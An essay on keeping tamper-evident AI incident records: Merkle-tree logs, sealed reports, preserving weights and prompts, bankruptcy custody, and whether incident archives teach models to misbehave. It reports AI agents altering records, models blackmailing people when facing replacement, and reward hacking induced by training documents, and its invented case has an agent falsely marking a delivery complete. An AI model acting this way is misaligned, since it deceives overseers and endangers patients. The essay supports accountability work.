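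An append-only log is a record that people can add entries to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system for monitoring the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in but did not disclose it, and the public learned of it weeks later. Today the major browsers reject most certificates that are not in a public log, so an issuer can no longer easily hide one.

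These logs depend on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a number of fixed length, called its hash. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. *RFC 9162*, a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how a log combines the hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. The custodian hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left. This last hash is the root. For four entries, A to D, it is

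root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

where H is the hash function. Real hashes have up to 78 digits, so this example uses a toy version with three. To join two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last three digits.

| | Original log | After someone edits entry C |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of A | 112 | 112 |
| Hash of B | 345 | 345 |
| Hash of C | 271 | 640 |
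| Hash of D | 908 | 908 |
| A and B joined | 751 | 751 |
| C and D joined | 169 | 276 |
| Root | 436 | 185 |

The custodian signs and publishes the root, 436. After the edit the root is 185, so anyone who kept the old number can tell the log has changed. A forger could get around the check in this toy version by adjusting another entry until the root was 436 again, but nobody knows how to do this with a real hash function.

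A reader can also check that entry C is in the log without seeing the others. The custodian supplies the hash of D (908) and the joined hash of A and B (751), and the reader uses them to recalculate the root. In a log with a million entries, this takes about 20 hashes.

The log can also grow without losing this protection. If a fifth entry has the hash 500, the new root combines that hash with the old root: 3 × 436 + 7 × 500 = 4,808, which gives 808. Someone who knows the old root can repeat this calculation to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. Ecosyste.ms' *CT Merkle*, which describes software for building such logs, calls this a consistency proof.

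A dishonest custodian could still show regulators one version of the log and the public another. An IETF draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), addresses this by having outside parties check the log and add their own signatures. They may also keep full copies. For AI incidents, these parties could include a university, an insurer and a regulator in another country, since they are unlikely to all benefit from losing the same entry.

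AI systems are another reason to protect records from alteration. Researchers at Anthropic found that some AI agents in simulated workplaces altered records and that one mislabelled a transcript. A company that lets AI agents maintain its incident files may therefore need to protect those files from the agents as well as from its staff.

A tamper-proof log can't ensure that anyone files a report or that the report is true. Cruise could have filed its misleading crash reports in such a log. The log would have proved only what Cruise reported and when, though that would have stopped the company from quietly replacing the reports later.

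### Sealed reports

When some details are too sensitive to publish right away, a company can write a full report, publish its hash immediately, and release the text on a fixed date. Anyone can then hash the text and check that the result matches the published hash.

The idea of proving that a record exists without revealing its contents is much older than computers. In 1676, the English scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a string of scrambled letters. When he explained the letters two years later, he proved that he had known the law in 1676 without telling his rivals what it was. For the same reason, security researchers sometimes publish the hash of a report on a software flaw while the manufacturer is still fixing it.

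A sealed report could preserve the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. Other researchers could then check METR's interpretation of the evidence once its commercial secrets were out of date.

If a sealed report is short or predictable, someone could guess its wording and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the writer should add a long random string before sealing the report. An independent custodian needs to keep a copy of the text, because the hash is useless if the company loses the only copy. The company could also seal several contradictory accounts and later open only the most convenient one. Numbering the reports and requiring the company to open all of them would prevent this.

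Britain withheld its Windscale report for thirty years. Sealed reports should be released sooner than that, because nobody can learn from them until they are. If other companies could now make the mistake that a sealed report describes, they need at least a short public warning in the meantime.

### Keeping enough to replay an incident

A transcript shows what an AI system did once. Investigators can rerun the system from the same starting point to estimate how often it would do the same thing and to test explanations, as AISI and Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If a failure does not recur in *n* replays, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 replays without a failure.

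To replay an incident accurately, investigators need the user's prompts and the developer's hidden instructions. They also need the version of the system, its settings and safety filters, and whatever it read from websites or other programs. The model's weights matter most, because written records can't replace them. They are also cheap to store, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

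In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company." It will also interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and keep the answers with a report. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

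Anthropic's reasons for the promise included research on past models, users' attachment to them, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and concern that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Accident investigation was not among the reasons. The promise is still useful to investigators, but it does not give them access. Many models leave service after about a year, and requests to a retired model then fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and retired it in August 2026. It does not plan to retire Mythos 5 before June 2027.

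Claude Opus 3 is the one exception so far. It retired in January 2026, but paying users can still talk to it and researchers can apply to use it through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no promise to do the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises with each one. Investigators would need much less than permanent public access. A company could load an old model for a few weeks whenever a regulator opened a case.

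OpenAI has not made a similar promise about GPT-4o. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Campaigners first asked for it back, then asked OpenAI to publish the weights, and by July were asking it at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The article also mentions seven lawsuits from November 2025 that accuse GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions. OpenAI may well be keeping the weights because of such cases, but a public promise would also protect evidence for people who have not yet sued.

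Keeping a model's weights can be dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström imagines a model that can help build biological weapons or improve itself. If a company has to shut it down in an emergency, keeping the weights may be reckless, because outsiders could steal them or an AI could copy them out. Storing the weights offline and encrypted, with the key split between several people, would reduce the risk, but deletion may still be right for the most dangerous models. The company should then keep the logs and publish its reasons for deleting the weights, since a company could use danger as an excuse to destroy evidence.

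### Thirty days of logs

Model weights are of limited use without the prompts. From June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had previously allowed no storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the aim as detecting misuse. Thirty days may be enough to catch an attack in progress, but not to investigate harm that a customer notices three months later.

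Many businesses did not want Anthropic to hold their data at all. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). According to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026), business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers by late November.

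Letting customers keep their own prompt logs protects trade secrets and patients' files better than a central store does. But it splits the evidence between Anthropic, which has the weights, and the customer, which has the prompts, and either may have something to hide. A hospital that gave an AI model careless instructions, for example, would hold the only proof of them. A legal duty to freeze logs once either side suspects an incident would help. Keeping hashes of the logs outside the customer's control would also help, because they would reveal later changes without exposing the prompts.

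### When the company fails

Anthropic's promise lasts as long as the company does. When a company fails, its records can be put up for sale. The owner of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters such as friends or therapists, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, the company offered its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or licence, although one of its chatbots, posing as a therapist, had told a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me".

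Two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that their notice put monthly users at over 20 million. The Justice Department's bankruptcy supervisor then asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on which data the company could sell. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

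A buyer won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Character.AI says user data will go with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

If the court approves these terms, the exception will protect children from a new owner that might exploit their conversations. But Character.AI has faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, and those conversations could be the best evidence of what its chatbots told them. According to Radar Digital's *Character.AI* (2026), the attorneys general wanted to guarantee the deletion of data before any transfer. Complete deletion would protect users' privacy but destroy evidence that families and researchers might need. Jones wants the court to pause the sale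 until it knows how the company built its models, because some of the data may have been illegal to collect.

A court could move the conversations relevant to a known or likely claim to an independent custodian instead of selling or destroying them. The custodian would open them only to the user, the user's family, or an investigator with a court order. The buyer would receive the business without them. Software customers already use a similar arrangement called escrow, in which an outside firm holds a program's source code and releases it if the supplier fails.

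AI companies would have to pay the custodian for storage in advance, perhaps through a small fee or an insurance policy, because a bankrupt company has other creditors to pay. The custodian would be an attractive target for hackers, so it should hold only the conversations connected to a possible incident.

### Corrections and replies

A record can keep every word unaltered and still mislead people if its summary is wrong. An incident record should therefore have three separate layers. The bottom layer contains the sources, such as transcripts and photographs, which nobody edits. The middle layer contains findings, each with a date, an author and a link to the source that supports it. The top layer is a short summary for people who will read nothing else, and editors may rewrite it as needed.

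Every old version of an incident record should stay visible. Wikipedia shows each change to an article and which account made it. Scientific journals normally leave a retracted paper online with a clear notice, so a reader who sees its claims elsewhere can find out that they were wrong. But not everyone sees the notice, and researchers often keep citing retracted papers for years.

Companies should be able to publish a reply beside any accusation against them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has let banks attach a public response to customers' complaints in its database, but they have to choose it from a list of standard phrases. A free-text reply with a length limit would be more informative. The company could also dispute the facts and submit evidence. If the company was right, editors would have to correct the summary, but the company could not remove the entry.

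This rule is harder to defend for individuals than for companies. An engineer wrongly blamed for a death may lose job offers for years, even if the correction is on the same page, because search results may show only the headline. Editors should put the word "withdrawn" in the headline and remove the names of private individuals. European data protection law also gives people, but not companies, a right to have some personal data erased.

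A custodian can delete a victim's name or a whole conversation without changing an append-only log if the log contains only hashes and the text is stored elsewhere. The remaining hash shows that something is missing, and a new entry can record who ordered the deletion and why. If the custodian also destroys the random string that was hashed with the text, nobody can use the hash to test guesses about what was deleted.

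### Making people look

For an AI company, the nearest equivalent of the stone on Aneyoshi's harbour road is the meeting that approves a new release. Before that meeting, the product team would have to search past incidents at its own company and others.

Surgical checklists provide a rough test of whether a compulsory step like this works. In 2009, researchers reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist for operations. Ontario later made such checklists compulsory, and a 2014 study of 101 hospitals there found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first study had no control group, so it may have overstated the benefit. It may also be that staff in the eight hospitals, which had volunteered, used the checklist to talk to one another, while many staff in Ontario only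 ticked the boxes.

If a release form has a box marked "past incidents checked", people could easily tick it without checking. It would be better to make the team name the three most similar incidents and explain in writing what would prevent each from happening again. Someone who does not report to the head of the product should judge the answers. The company should also keep them so that a later investigator can see whether it missed a warning or read it and released the product anyway.

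Ranking search results matters because a long, unranked list is little better than none. Suppose a search returns 200 incidents, of which four are relevant, and the team reads 20. If the order is random, the team will find 0.4 relevant incidents on average. This is a reason to improve search tools and group similar cases rather than discard records.

Each recommendation also needs an owner and a deadline. The owner should be a post, such as the head of testing, rather than a named person, who will probably leave. A successor would receive the list of open recommendations on the first day. The National Transportation Safety Board also tracks its recommendations, but only from outside the companies.

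Companies can also schedule a retelling, for example by having new staff work through an old incident each year before they hear how it ended. Software engineers use a more automatic method, regression testing. When they fix a bug, they add a test that fails if the bug comes back. An AI company could likewise test every new model in the situations where earlier ones failed.

Passing such a test can give false reassurance. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's models had blackmailed people in fictional tests. They trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations, which lowered its rate of misconduct in the tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. But training so close to the test did little to improve behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet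 4.5, trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than a later model trained differently. Companies should therefore reserve some variations of each old incident for testing only.

### Could the records teach AI systems to misbehave?

AI companies train their models on huge amounts of public text, which could include a public archive of AI misconduct. Models might learn from the archive that AI systems are supposed to lie and resist control.

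Experiments give this worry some support. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about AI systems that gamed their scoring. The documents described this behaviour without demonstrating it, yet some of the models became more likely to do it. Later training of the kind companies normally use removed the worst of the behaviour.

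Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger test. They trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words) and varied only the text about AI. In two versions, invented documents about AI made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one good and one bad choice. The scenarios were split into two sets, and the invented documents covered situations like those in only one set. The table shows how often the models made the bad choice before any safety training.

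| Training text | Questions that the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |
| Web text without most mentions of AI | 31% | 22% |

Ordinary text about AI seems to make models behave worse, since removing it helped. But adding a very large number of accounts of misconduct had only a small effect, which did not spread to other situations. After safety training, the model trained on these accounts behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Their models were far smaller than today's best ones, and they trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

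Incident records would also be a much smaller part of the training data. If the 6,173 reports in the AI Incident Database averaged 1,000 words, they would come to about 8 million tokens. The experiment added about 5.5 billion tokens of invented misconduct, nearly 700 times as many. News sites also cover the best-known incidents, so the real share is larger, but deleting the database would not remove those articles.

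Adding good examples seems to work better than removing bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the blackmail came partly from what models had learned about AI from science fiction. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow and on stories of AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the helpful documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment described an AI that considered a bad action and rejected it. An incident record could likewise explain what the system should have done. This would also be useful to people, although nobody has tested whether it changes how models learn from real incident reports.

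Custodians should be more cautious with raw transcripts than with written accounts. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models trained on the recorded actions of AI agents that had been told to misbehave. Removing the harmful actions from the data did not remove the bad influence. Custodians should therefore keep complete transcripts behind a login and mark them with a code that means "do not train on this", though the code works only if developers respect it. Tice and colleagues also suggest withholding detailed accounts of how companies monitor their models' reasoning, because a model could use them to learn when it is being watched.

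### One incident over fifteen years

Calder is an invented company whose AI agent orders medicines for hospitals. One day a supplier's website stops responding, and the agent marks a delivery of blood thinners as complete so it can finish its task. A pharmacist notices the empty shelf and borrows blood thinners from another hospital, so nobody comes to harm. Calder adds a rule that a person must scan each box before the agent can record a delivery.

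Thirty people at Calder know about the incident. If a fifth of those remaining leave each year, about 12 will be left after 4 years, 4 after 9 years and 1 after 15 years.

| Year | Event | Ordinary internal file | Record built to resist forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent records a false delivery | An engineer writes "sync error, fixed"; the logs expire after 30 days | Calder sends the transcript and system version to an outside custodian, which adds their hash to a public log |
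| 2 | Calder retires the model | Calder deletes the weights | Calder keeps the weights, and replays show that the agent was at fault rather than the website |
| 4 | Most of the witnesses have left | The scanning rule remains, but without a reason | The head of medication safety owns the rule, and new staff study the incident |
| 6 | A larger company buys Calder | Only unfinished files move to the new system | The buyer asks the custodian to delete the entry, but may only add a reply |
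| 9 | Managers want to drop the scan to save time | They find no reason to keep it and drop it | A required search finds the incident, and they must answer it in writing |
| 11 | The supplier's website fails again | The agent records a false delivery and a patient dies | The scan prevents the error, if the managers kept it |
| 12–15 | The patient's family sues | The buyer truthfully replies that it knows of no earlier incident | If the managers dropped the scan and a patient died, the family gets the transcript and the managers' answer |

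The ordinary file is inadequate from the first day, because only people who were there could understand its three-word description. Each later loss has an innocent explanation. Calder saves storage space, the buyer tidies its files, and the managers remove a step that seems to have no purpose. Nobody lies to the family, but they cannot learn that the company had a warning eleven years earlier.

The better record can fail too. Its first summary wrongly gives the supplier's website as the cause, and the error stands for two years. By then the old website is gone, so the replays use an imitation and the buyer's lawyers can dispute the replays. In year nine, the search could miss the incident if the new product calls deliveries "fulfilment". The managers could also read the record, decide that a repeat is unlikely and drop the scan anyway. In that case the patient dies despite the record, although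 the family can prove what the managers knew.

The most likely failure is that Calder never files an entry. Nobody was hurt, so the new reporting laws probably wouldn't require one, and a careful lawyer might point out that it could one day help someone sue. The custodian would then have no entry to keep, and the search in year nine would find nothing.
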